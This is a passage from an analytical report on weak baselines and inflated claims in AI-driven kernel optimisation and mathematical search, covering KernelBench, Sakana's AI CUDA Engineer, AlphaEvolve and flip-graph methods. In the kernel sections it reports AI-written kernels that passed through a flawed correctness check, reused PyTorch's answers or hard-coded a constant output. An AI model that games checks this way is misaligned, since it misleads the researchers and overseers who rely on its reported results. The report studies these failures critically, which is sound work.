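The next baseline up is compiled PyTorch. The torch.compile command makes PyTorch examine the whole program and merge several operations into one kernel, which is called fusion. The baselines above that are the vendors' libraries with the best settings for the chip, and then kernels that experts have written by hand for one job. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlashAttention, a hand-designed kernel for a central step in language models, runs two to four times faster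 than the standard version.

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found in *KernelBench* that compiled PyTorch was sometimes slower than standard PyTorch, because compilation adds a fixed overhead to every run, which matters for small kernels. On single operations, DeepSeek's R1 model wrote a kernel that beat standard PyTorch in 12% of tasks and compiled PyTorch in 38%. Reporting only the compiled baseline, supposedly the stronger one, would have roughly tripled the model's reported success rate. For any one task, the fair PyTorch baseline is whichever version runs faster.

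### Warm-up, input size and hardware

The first runs of a GPU program are slow because the processor is still raising its clock speed and filling its caches. With compiled PyTorch, the first run also includes compilation. If a researcher counts those runs for the baseline but not for the new kernel, the measured speedup grows. *The FM Agent* (2025) raised KernelBench's untimed warm-up runs from 1 to 32 and its timed runs from 10 to 128.

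Input size matters because launching a kernel takes time however little work the kernel does. If a launch takes 5 microseconds and a program has three operations with 1 microsecond of work each, standard PyTorch takes 3 × (5 + 1) = 18 microseconds. A fused kernel does the same work in one launch and takes 5 + 3 = 8 microseconds, so it is 2.25 times faster. With inputs 500 times larger, the times are 1,515 and 1,505 microseconds, so the saved launches speed up the program by less than 1%. Fusion can still help at that size if it also reduces memory traffic.

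The Stanford group that runs KernelBench later found that dozens of its original tasks finished in microseconds. For *KernelBench v0.1*, the group resized the tasks to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds. The running time of ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 milliseconds to 6.97.

Whether a kernel beats the baseline can also depend on the chip. Ouyang and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek R1 kernels for sequences of operations on two Nvidia GPUs. The kernels beat standard PyTorch in 36% of tasks on one GPU and 47% on the other.

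### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana's system used language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs. The models then rewrote each kernel repeatedly, tracking which versions were correct and fast, until they had 40 versions per operation. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran the system on all 250 tasks in KernelBench.

Sakana AI claimed that its system wrote kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch for common operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. That range described the extreme end of the paper's results. The system matched or beat standard PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 over all 250, including the failures. It matched or beat compiled PyTorch on 149 tasks, but on complete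 neural networks its median speedup over compiled PyTorch was 0.92, which is a slowdown.

Then users began timing the kernels themselves. One that Sakana had listed as 150 times faster was about 3 times slower, an error of a factor of 450. A flaw in the evaluation code had let some kernels skip the correctness check. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 401*, described this as the system marking its own homework. The team already knew about this kind of risk, because it had thrown out some early results after finding that the system had reused PyTorch's answers.

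Sakana acknowledged the flaw in a statement and wrote, "We deeply apologize for our oversight to our readers." David Ha, the chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the gains would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level," according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That means speedups of 1.1 to 2 times, instead of 10 to 100 times.

### A broken test and a weak baseline

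The flaw in the correctness test explains only part of the inflated speedups. A kernel that skips its work looks fast, but so can a correct kernel if the baseline does a lot of work that the task doesn't require. Fixing the test won't remove the error from the baseline.

The best example is the kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which Sakana advertised as 57 times faster than PyTorch. A diagonal matrix contains zeros everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying by it only scales each row of the other matrix by one number. Sakana's kernel scaled the rows, but the benchmark's PyTorch code built the full matrix, zeros included, and ran an ordinary matrix multiplication. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, that takes 1,000 times as many multiplications.

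PyTorch can scale rows in one line of code, and the kernel would probably have shown little or no speedup over that line. The slow version came with the benchmark, but Sakana chose to highlight the result.

*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the first paper, used this kernel as an example of a misleading speedup, this time measured at 51×. Another example was a kernel that appeared 124 times faster because the task's last steps turned every possible input into the same constant, which the model wrote into the kernel.

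They then went through KernelBench's 200 tasks below the level of complete networks and flagged 88 as compromised, 74 of them for inefficient baseline code. The other 14 had outputs that were too small or varied too little to reveal mistakes. The revised system's average speedup was 3.13 with the flagged tasks included and 1.49 without them.

The second figure is more believable, but it depends on judgement. A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided which baselines were inefficient. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had earlier removed only 43 tasks from the whole benchmark, and the Stanford group kept some of those because real programs contain similar redundancy. If programmers write the slow version, a tool that fixes it is useful, although it hasn't discovered a faster kernel.

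### What robust-kbench changed

The revised paper introduced a benchmark, robust-kbench, with tasks from practical networks, including parts of Meta's Llama language model. It checks each kernel with several input sizes, starting values and random seeds, and the kernel's answers must match PyTorch's to within 0.00001. Lange and colleagues timed each kernel 2,000 times after 25 warm-up runs. Besides the usual "forward" kernels, which compute a network's output, they tested "backward" kernels, which compute the adjustments the network needs during training.

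The table gives the speedups for six of their kernels on two Nvidia GPUs, the H100 for data centres and the RTX 4090 for home computers.

| Kernel | H100, over standard PyTorch | RTX 4090, over standard PyTorch | H100, over compiled PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 12.52 | 4.08 | 0.18 |
| Llama RMS normalization | 3.93 | 3.46 | 2.39 |
| ResNet block | 2.49 | 1.34 | 2.59 |
| Llama feed-forward block | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
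| Cross-entropy loss | 0.91 | 0.99 | 24.87 |
| Linear layer, backward | 1.19 | 0.87 | 1.84 |

Layer normalization has the best score in the first column and the worst in the last. Its kernel is more than 12 times faster than standard PyTorch but takes over five times as long as the compiled version. The cross-entropy loss kernel is slightly slower than standard PyTorch but 25 times faster than the compiled version, which must have been exceptionally slow. Neither the 12-fold nor the 25-fold speedup is evidence of a good kernel. The RMS normalization and ResNet kernels are more convincing because they beat both baselines on both chips.

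Even the revised paper is inconsistent about the baseline for layer normalization. According to a note, the speedups are relative to compiled PyTorch, but the table lists the 12.52x speedup as relative to standard PyTorch. The table is probably right, because in the February paper this kernel was also much faster than standard PyTorch (7.84x) and slower than the compiled version (0.69x).

Some kernels also lost their advantage when Lange and colleagues changed the input size. The kernels for layer normalization and a simple linear layer did worse on sizes the search had not used, but the ResNet kernel kept its advantage.

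A 1.49-fold speedup can still be useful. The search cost about $5 in model fees per kernel and took an hour and a half on four GPUs, which is 21,600 seconds of GPU time. If the original kernel takes 1 millisecond, the new one saves a third of a millisecond per run, so it takes about 66 million runs to save as much GPU time as the search used. A large AI service would easily reach that number, but a research project might never do so.

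Sakana AI's announcement page now carries the revised abstract, which says that the kernels outperform PyTorch but gives no multiple.

### How KernelBench keeps score

KernelBench's tasks fall into three levels: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete networks. A model receives PyTorch code and has to write a faster replacement that gives the same answers on random inputs. The main score is

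fastₚ = (tasks with a correct kernel whose speedup is above *p*) / (all tasks).

fast₀ is the share of kernels that are correct, and fast₁ is the share that are both correct and faster than the baseline. Because incorrect kernels count as failures, a model can't raise its score by attempting only easy tasks. But a kernel that is 1% faster counts the same toward fast₁ as one that is 100 times faster, and a slow baseline makes a high fast₁ easier to reach.

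In early 2025, Ouyang and colleagues found that the best models beat standard PyTorch on 12% of single operations, 36% of sequences of operations and 12% of complete networks. When the models could see error messages and timings and retry, the figures rose to 43%, 72% and 18%. METR argued in *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) that the benchmark's first results, which cost less than $1 per problem, had captured only a small fraction of what models could do. The AI side of a comparison can also be undertuned, as it was in the first San Diego test of Google's chip-placement agent.

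Three studies from 2026 show how much the baseline still matters. *CUDA Agent* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. Zhang and colleagues, at Meta and Stanford, rechecked KernelBench with a stronger PyTorch baseline and stricter tests. *CompoundingKernel*, by Qu, Wang and colleagues, describes an Amazon system in which more than a thousand agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, searched for kernels for Nvidia's B200 chip. The tasks came from Nvidia's SOL-ExecBench benchmark.

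| Kernels | Tasks | Average speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA Agent | KernelBench sequences | 2.80 | Compiled PyTorch |
| GPT-5.5 | All of KernelBench | 1.43 | Standard PyTorch |
| GPT-5.5, stricter tests | All of KernelBench | 0.88 | Standard PyTorch with one setting changed |
| GPT-5.5, 16-bit numbers | KernelBench sequences | 1.63 | Standard PyTorch, 16-bit numbers |
| CompoundingKernel | SOL-ExecBench | 4.47 | Nvidia's optimized PyTorch code |
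| The same Amazon kernels | SOL-ExecBench | 11.2 | Compiled PyTorch, default settings |

The setting in the third row is called TF32. Recent Nvidia GPUs contain Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for ordinary 32-bit numbers only if the programmer turns on TF32, which rounds the numbers slightly. KernelBench had left TF32 off, so a model could appear to beat PyTorch by writing a kernel that merely called Nvidia's library with this faster mode on.

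On sequences of operations, this setting alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter tests lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. The tests mattered more on single operations, where they exposed kernels that gave correct answers only for the kind of numbers in the standard test, including one with an apparent speedup of 374. GPT-5.5 still beat the stronger baseline on 53% of all tasks, but its average speedup was below 1 because its slow kernels lost by more than its fast ones gained.

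The TF32 baseline can be disputed because a kernel that computes at full precision now has to beat one that rounds. Zhang and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy negligible for running neural networks, and KernelBench's error tolerance allows it. They made the test easier for the models by comparing their kernels with standard rather than compiled PyTorch, but they allowed each model only five separate attempts per task, without feedback. With 16-bit numbers, where PyTorch uses Tensor Cores automatically, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times faster than PyTorch on sequences. The result therefore corrects an inflated score but does not show that language models cannot beat PyTorch.

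If CUDA Agent's compiled baseline also left TF32 off, the agent's 2.80 speedup is too high as well. Azalia Mirhoseini, one of the lead researchers on Google's chip-placement paper, co-authored both KernelBench and its stricter successor.

Amazon's two speedup figures, 4.47 and 11.2, describe the same kernels. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to their GPUs running at a higher clock speed than the ones on Nvidia's site, which made local timings about 1.19 times faster, and to compiled PyTorch being about 2.11 times slower than Nvidia's baseline. Multiplying 4.47 by both factors gives 11.2. They use the smaller figure as their headline, updated to 4.40 a day later, and write that Nvidia's baseline "is the comparison that counts."

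Even that baseline has a weakness, because libraries do not yet use the B200's new hardware features for many of the benchmark's operations. Part of the 4.40 therefore comes from writing for a new chip before the library programmers have caught up. That is valuable, but the advantage may shrink as the libraries improve.

### Measuring against the hardware limit

Every software baseline can become outdated, so some researchers also compare kernels with the fastest time the chip could possibly achieve. The Stanford group calculates this limit for multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. The task needs about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The chip can do both at once, so the limit is 0.138 milliseconds. If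 someone reports a faster time, the kernel is not doing the whole task or the timing is wrong.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) builds this limit into its score. If *b* is the baseline's time, *k* the new kernel's and *s* the limit, the score is

(*b* − *s*) / ((*k* − *s*) + (*b* − *s*)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the baseline takes 10 milliseconds, the limit is 1 millisecond and a new kernel takes 2.5, the kernel's speedup is 4 and its score is 9 / 10.5, or 0.86. The score still depends on the baseline. If the baseline took 20 milliseconds, the same kernel would score 0.93. Nvidia publishes its baseline's times but has not released the code, so outsiders can see how hard the baseline is to beat but can't tell whether an easy improvement would make it faster.

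The limits suggest that kernels could run much faster than standard PyTorch. According to *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the program that calculates them, a perfect kernel would be 4.3 times faster on average for KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times faster for its complete networks. No real kernel can reach these limits, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip. Still, a speedup of 3 over standard PyTorch would be close to the limit for a single operation but far from it for a network.

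### Google's own kernels

AlphaEvolve's 23% speedup of the Gemini training kernel is much smaller than Sakana's headline claim, but it was measured against a stronger baseline, the method Google was already using in production. Novikov and colleagues also reported a 32% speedup for a FlashAttention kernel over code that Google's compiler had already optimized.

A 1.32x speedup over such code can be more impressive than a 10x speedup over a poor PyTorch program. FlashAttention is already two to four times faster than standard attention, so Google could have advertised a speedup of roughly 2.6x to 5.3x for the same kernel by choosing standard attention as the baseline. The figures come from different chips and models, so this estimate is only illustrative.

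Production use also helps to rule out Sakana's first fault. If the Gemini kernel had skipped part of its work, the errors would probably have shown up in training. Production use does less to rule out a weak baseline, because a company can run mediocre code for years without noticing, and outsiders cannot time the old kernel. The 32% figure is for one configuration of the attention kernel and may not carry over to others.

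### Kernel speedups in system cards

AI companies also use kernel speedups to judge how much their models could help with AI research. They report the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists a "Kernels task" among its internal AI research evaluations. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, gives a 190-fold speedup for Claude Opus 4.6 and a 399-fold speedup for the later Claude Mythos Preview on the hard version of a kernel task.

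The summary does not identify the starting code, so it is hard to judge the final kernel from its speedup of 399. The starting code was probably very slow. If standard PyTorch is on average only 4.3 times slower than the hardware limit on single operations, a kernel can rarely be hundreds of times faster than PyTorch. Speedups that large are possible, since one of Amazon's kernels ran 1,062 times faster than Nvidia's baseline, but only two of 209 kernels were more than 100 times faster.

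The two scores can still be compared with each other. If both models started from the same code, its running time cancels out, and Mythos Preview's kernel was 2.1 times (399/190) as fast as Opus 4.6's. That is a substantial improvement however slow the starting code was. Judging whether either model can do a kernel engineer's work would also require the running time of an engineer's kernel on the same task.

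## Would a simpler search have found the same thing?

A simpler search might also have found a record-breaking result. Testing this requires comparing the AI system with a simpler search method, as well as comparing its result with the old record.

The two searches need the same budget, because repeated attempts can produce a record by luck. Suppose a language model has a 1 in 500 chance of writing a record-breaking program on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts is 1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 98%. So if an elaborate system calls the same model 2,000 times and breaks the record, that result doesn't show that the system's design helped. The record is still valid, but it is unclear whether the credit belongs to the system, the language model inside it or the people who set up the problem.

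### Twenty dollars per problem

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, which Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal released in February 2026, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems for which AlphaEvolve had reported records. They used ShinkaEvolve because it is similar to AlphaEvolve, which is not public.

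Independent sampling sends the same prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, shows the model three that ran successfully, with their scores, and asks for 20 more. The three are chosen at random, regardless of score, and the process starts again from scratch after ten rounds. Each method could spend $20 per problem on model fees, and all received the same prompt, with very little expert advice.

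| Problem | Better if | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
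| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spacing 16 points evenly | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88927 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Spreading 11 points in a triangle | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Balls touching a central ball in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
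| Packing 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems and tied it on two. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four.

The results are better evidence about ShinkaEvolve than about AlphaEvolve. On four of the nine problems, none of the $20 searches reached even the record that stood before AlphaEvolve. In the 11-dimensional problem they found at most 438 balls, when mathematicians already knew how to place 592. AlphaEvolve beat the old record on all nine, but this was guaranteed because the researchers chose the problems from its list of successes. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown and was probably much larger than $20. *EvoX* (2026), which describes a newer code-evolution system, gives no cost comparison with AlphaEvolve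 because DeepMind has not published how many rounds AlphaEvolve's searches took.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. A single run is a noisy measure of a system that sometimes gets stuck. The researchers probably didn't undertune it deliberately, though. Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed ShinkaEvolve, one of the system's developers helped with the runs, and the team adjusted some of its settings after finding that the defaults were not competitive.

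The simple methods did about as well outside mathematics. On ten tasks of writing programs for hard problems like scheduling, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat a specialized system called AIDE on six, although the researchers first had to add a debugging step. They also tested systems that design "scaffolds," which are programs that combine several calls to a language model to answer a question. On new competition mathematics questions, the designs from every automated search did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had tested each design on so few questions that they mostly picked designs that had scored well by luck.

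### Expert advice in the prompt

The prompt is also part of the search budget, because it can contain expert help. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem advises the model to put larger circles near the centre and suggests a standard optimization program. ShinkaEvolve found its record packing in all three runs with this prompt, and in one of three with a minimal prompt. This is weak evidence by itself, since a split at least this favourable to the usual prompt would occur one time in five if the prompts were equally good.

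The same expert prompt lowered the simple methods' scores, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the prompt to prevent the mistakes their system tends to make. In an earlier experiment, independent sampling reached ShinkaEvolve's record when the prompt included an exact procedure for choosing the radii. So giving every method the same prompt does not guarantee a fair test, and a prompt with little advice is probably safest.

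### A better formulation beat a better search

The uncertainty inequality shows how much depends on how people set up a problem. It concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. Beyond some distance from zero, the function is never negative. The same is true of the transform, though its distance may differ. For functions that meet certain conditions, the product of the two distances cannot fall below some constant, which nobody knows exactly. The product for any such function is an upper limit on the constant, so mathematicians look for functions with a small product.

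In 2017 three mathematicians built functions from four Hermite polynomials, which leaves only three numbers to choose, and got a limit of 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods used the same setup, and all four got 0.3521.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight pieces instead of four and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all reached 0.3482. Searching the old setup had lowered the limit by 0.0002, and changing the setup lowered it by a further 0.0039, almost 20 times as much.

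The gain came from searching a larger family of functions. Every function made of four pieces is also a function made of eight, with four of them set to zero, so the larger family must contain something at least as good. Four different searches of the smaller family agreed on 0.3521, so that is probably close to the best it allows, and a cleverer search of it would probably have gained little. Restricting the search can also limit every method. When the researchers capped the radius of the circles in the packing problem at 0.1, all three methods stopped at 2.514.

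People chose both setups. In this example most of the credit belongs to whoever decided to try eight pieces, and very little to any of the search systems.

### Does the extra machinery ever help?

*CodeEvolve* (2025) has evidence on the other side. Its developers tested their full system, a version with simplified evolution, and a version with no evolution. For packing 32 circles, only the full version beat AlphaEvolve's published score. For 26 circles, the simplified version also beat AlphaEvolve's score, but it needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full one. The developers were testing their own system on two versions of one problem, so the results show that the extra parts can help but not how often they do.

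DeepMind published the best test of its own system in May 2026. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write proofs in Lean. Their full system keeps a shared collection of partial proofs, has other models rank them, evolves the most promising ones and can call AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized theorem prover. It solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted.

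They then gave the same nine problems to a basic version, in which copies of the model work separately, each trying a proof, reading Lean's error messages and trying again. This version solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two problems, but it cost about twice as much as the simpler versions on most of the others.

The test favours the full system because the team compared the versions only on the nine problems that the full system had already solved. The basic version might have solved some of the other 344, but nobody has checked. The language model mattered more than the components around it. The basic version solved none of the nine when the team replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with smaller models, and AlphaProof solved none by itself.

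Tsoukalas and colleagues had a reasonable explanation for building the complicated system first. When they planned the work, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, but the models later improved. A weak control can therefore become competitive as models improve.

### Ordinary optimization software

Some rivals to AlphaEvolve use no language model. A general-purpose solver, for example, takes a quantity to maximize and a list of constraints, then searches for a solution. For circle packing, the constraints are that every circle lies inside the square and that the centres of any two circles are at least as far apart as the sum of their radii.

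In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Berthold, Kamp and colleagues ran two unmodified solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP, on three kinds of problem from AlphaEvolve's list. For 32 circles in a square, they found a total radius of 2.93957, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.93794. They also slightly improved its arrangements of 16 points in the plane and 14 points in space.

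Two of the five researchers work for FICO, which sells Xpress, so they had a reason to make it look good. But the team checked every solution with DeepMind's own validation code, and anyone can repeat the check. The solvers did not need unusual computing power. A follow-up paper, *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026), describes typical runs of about four hours on a single thread. Xpress has been able to handle such problems since 2022, so this baseline was available when DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve.

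The team had the advantage of hindsight, since AlphaEvolve's results led them to these problems. They also chose problems that suit solvers. Circle packing needs only textbook geometry, but keeping hexagons from overlapping takes a more specialized formulation, which a person has to know or work out.

Code evolution often produces programs that rely on similar software. Berthold and colleagues point out that when OpenEvolve, an open-source copy of AlphaEvolve, worked on circle packing, its language model settled on SLSQP, a standard optimizer in a free Python library. *EvoX* reports a program that starts from a honeycomb-like layout and refines it with the same optimizer. In such cases the language model contributes a good starting layout and the choice of tool, while the optimizer does most of the searching.

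Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) accept part of this criticism. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which tests AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, they write that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. Their case for AlphaEvolve is that it handles many different problems with little expert supervision, and that preparing each one took at most a few hours on average. This is a claim about human time, so the right control would be an expert with a solver and the same few hours per problem, but nobody has run that test.

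### Records smaller than the rounding allowance

Competing systems now improve the 26-circle packing by such small amounts that the checking program's tolerance for overlap between circles matters. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap, ShinkaEvolve's allows one ten-millionth and OpenEvolve's allows one millionth.

*FrugalEvo* (2026) reports a packing of 26 circles whose radii sum to 2.635996, found for $1.68 in model fees. ShinkaEvolve's earlier figure was 0.000013 lower, at 2.635983. *FrugalEvo* explains that its program slightly enlarged the circles within the checker's tolerance. If the checker uses OpenEvolve's tolerance, two circles may overlap by a millionth, so each radius can grow by half a millionth. Across 26 circles, that adds 0.000013, which could account for the whole gain. ShinkaEvolve's own lead over AlphaEvolve, about 0.00012, is too large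 to explain this way.

### Random walks from the schoolbook method

AI and simpler searches have competed for longer in matrix multiplication. *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Moosbauer, 2022) presented the main rival to AI, the flip graph method, about two months after DeepMind announced AlphaTensor. The method uses no machine learning. It starts from a correct scheme, such as the schoolbook method, and makes random changes that keep it correct.

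The basic change, a flip, needs two products that share a factor. Suppose a scheme adds the product *a* × *b* to entry *c* of the answer and the product *a* × *b*′ to entry *d*. The flip replaces the first product with *a* × (*b* + *b*′). Entry *c* now contains an unwanted *a* × *b*′, but the scheme already calculates that as its second product and can subtract it. The scheme still has two products and gives the right answer.

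Flips alone never save a multiplication, but they change which factors the products have in common. Eventually two products may have the same pair of factors. If the scheme calculates *a* × *b* separately for entries *c* and *d*, it can then calculate the product once and use it for both. This step, called a reduction, lowers the number of multiplications by one. The program makes random flips until a reduction is possible, makes the reduction and continues. Kauers and Moosbauer worked modulo 2, where there are fewer possible factors, so products are more likely to share one. Their program could take 100 million steps in minutes.

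More than 95% of random walks that started from the schoolbook method for multiplying 3×3 matrices reached 23 multiplications, matching the 1976 record. Similar walks matched the best known count for every size up to 5×5 except 5×5 itself, including AlphaTensor's 47 for 4×4 matrices modulo 2. For multiplying a 4×4 matrix by a 4×5 one, AlphaTensor had lowered the record from 64 multiplications to 63. The random walks reached 60 modulo 2 and 62 for ordinary numbers.

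The 5×5 case shows why credit can be hard to divide. Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 multiplications by starting from AlphaTensor's scheme. Their walks got only to 97 from the schoolbook method, so they still needed the AI's result. A year later, *Adaptive Flip Graph Algorithm for Matrix Multiplication* (2023), by Arai and colleagues, reached 94 from the schoolbook method on a single processor thread, whereas AlphaTensor had used a 64-core TPU. Their program worked up through smaller matrices and occasionally accepted an extra multiplication to escape dead ends.

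AlphaEvolve's schemes have been harder to reach this way. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) linked the searches for different sizes, so that a good scheme for one size could be a starting point for the next, and improved about thirty records. Some of the searches started from AlphaEvolve's schemes, but all the improvements they produced were also found without them. Three of the new records seem to hold only modulo 2.

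But the lowest count Kauers and Wood reached for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one was 64, and AlphaEvolve's is 63. The AlphaEvolve scheme needs the fraction ½, as does the 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices, and ½ does not exist modulo 2 because doubling any number there gives 0. Kauers and Wood also tried arithmetic modulo 3 and modulo 5, where halving is possible, and found no new records. However, Kaporin's numerical method, which did not use AI, had found a 48-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices to within rounding error in 2024.

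The two approaches now build on each other's results. *Fast Matrix Multiplication via Ternary Meta Flip Graphs* (2025) took its starting schemes from AlphaTensor, AlphaEvolve and several earlier flip graph searches. A follow-up, *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026), reports better counts for 207 sizes than the project's own open-source collection previously held. When a new record builds on both kinds of search, the question of which one found it may have no useful answer.

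### The problems that went unlisted

A list of successes cannot show how good a search system is, because a system that tries enough problems will improve a few records. DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve more than 50 mathematical problems but at first described only the 13, or about 20%, on which the system had improved the record. Davis complained that readers could not learn what the others were. DeepMind explained online that, "to avoid clutter," it had left out the problems where AlphaEvolve only equalled the record. Thirteen is 20% of 65, so either the percentage was imprecise or there were well over 50 problems.

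Davis gave the 11-dimensional ball problem as an example. AlphaEvolve's improvement from 592 to 593 is much stronger evidence of an effective search if it tried only that dimension than if it tried many and succeeded in one. Davis also asked how many hours people had spent, how many settings they had tried and how much computing they had used, on failures as well as successes.

DeepMind has since answered much of this. In the 67-problem study, from November 2025, the team gives details for every problem and commits to including every case it found in which AlphaEvolve fell short of the best known construction. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known answer for most problems and improved on it for several. The study reports that the cheapest way to beat the published record on one autocorrelation problem was to run a small language model many times, for a few dollars in total. On a harder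 problem, the small model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

The study doesn't settle how much credit AlphaEvolve deserves, because its cost experiments compared AlphaEvolve only with itself, varying the number of parallel threads and the choice of language model. Georgiev and colleagues could also have run a solver or plain repeated sampling on the same 67 problems, including the ones where AlphaEvolve failed.

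DeepMind reported its failures on Erdős problems from the start, and counting them raises the apparent cost of each proof. Tsoukalas and colleagues report a few hundred dollars in model fees per solved problem, and note that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems were solvable. If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each of the nine proofs. The true figure may be higher, because the system worked on an unsolved problem for up to 3,000 rounds before stopping.

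## Which rules for choosing baselines would make claims trustworthy?

Most of the faults in these disputes would have been cheap to prevent. One line of PyTorch would have shown Sakana that its 57-fold speedup came from a slow baseline. A chemist who knew the tantalum-chromium oxides could have traced MatterGen's compound back to the 1970s without a new experiment. Seven rules would cover the faults described at the start:

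1. State the exact setting of the record and the date on which it stood.
2. Have specialists search the prior art.
3. Compare the result with the strongest method that practitioners use, tuned by someone who wants that method to win.
4. Give every method the same budget, or report what each one received.
5. Measure the quantity that matters, not only a proxy for it.
6. Check that a result is valid before measuring how much better it is.
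7. Release enough for outsiders to rerun the comparison, and report the failures.

Stating the setting and the date prevents two of the seven faults, using an outdated record and using a record from a different setting. Checking validity prevents none of them, because they are all bad comparisons. It is on the list because a speedup means nothing if the answer is wrong, as when a kernel skips its work.

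Under the rule about setting and date, AlphaEvolve's best-known claim would be that its method multiplies 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, or of blocks, exactly with 48 multiplications, and that the best exact method known in May 2025 needed 49. This wording is clumsier than "improves Strassen," but the older methods and Kaporin's numerical scheme would not contradict it.

The prior art rule calls for specialists because software that looks for an identical formula will often find nothing. Cheetham and Seshadri use GNoME's TbHo₂Tm₉Co₄ to show how a chemist searches. Terbium, holmium and thulium are all rare-earth metals and make up 12 of the 16 atoms, so there are three rare-earth atoms for every cobalt atom. Chemists already know compounds with that ratio for most of the rare earths. The way researchers write a formula can also help or hinder a search. GNoME's archive lists one compound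 as Ac(ErB₈)₃. Written as AcEr₃(B₆)₄, it is recognizable as a hexaboride, a member of a well-known family.

The tuning rule requires that each method be tuned by someone who wants it to do well, because good intentions were not enough in chip placement. Google's researchers corresponded with a developer of RePlAce but ran the program close to its default settings. The San Diego group followed Google's published instructions but still undertrained Google's agent. Each method's own developers would have had a strong reason to find better settings. Contests meet the rule automatically because each team enters its own program.

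### What the rules would have caught

| Claim | Problem | Rules that would have caught it | What would have slipped through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's 4×4 scheme | Many accounts left out the setting, and DeepMind did not mention Kaporin's 48 | Setting and date; prior art | Whether a scheme that is correct to within rounding error counts as a record |
| GNoME's crystals | Close relatives of known compounds counted as new | Prior art | Stability, because nobody knows which competing compounds the databases lack |
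| A-Lab's 41 compounds | Poor fits to the X-ray data, and known disordered compounds counted as new | Validity; prior art | Whether a disordered version of a target counts as a success |
| MatterGen's oxide | A variant of an oxide known since 1971 | Prior art | How far a composition must differ from a known one to be new |
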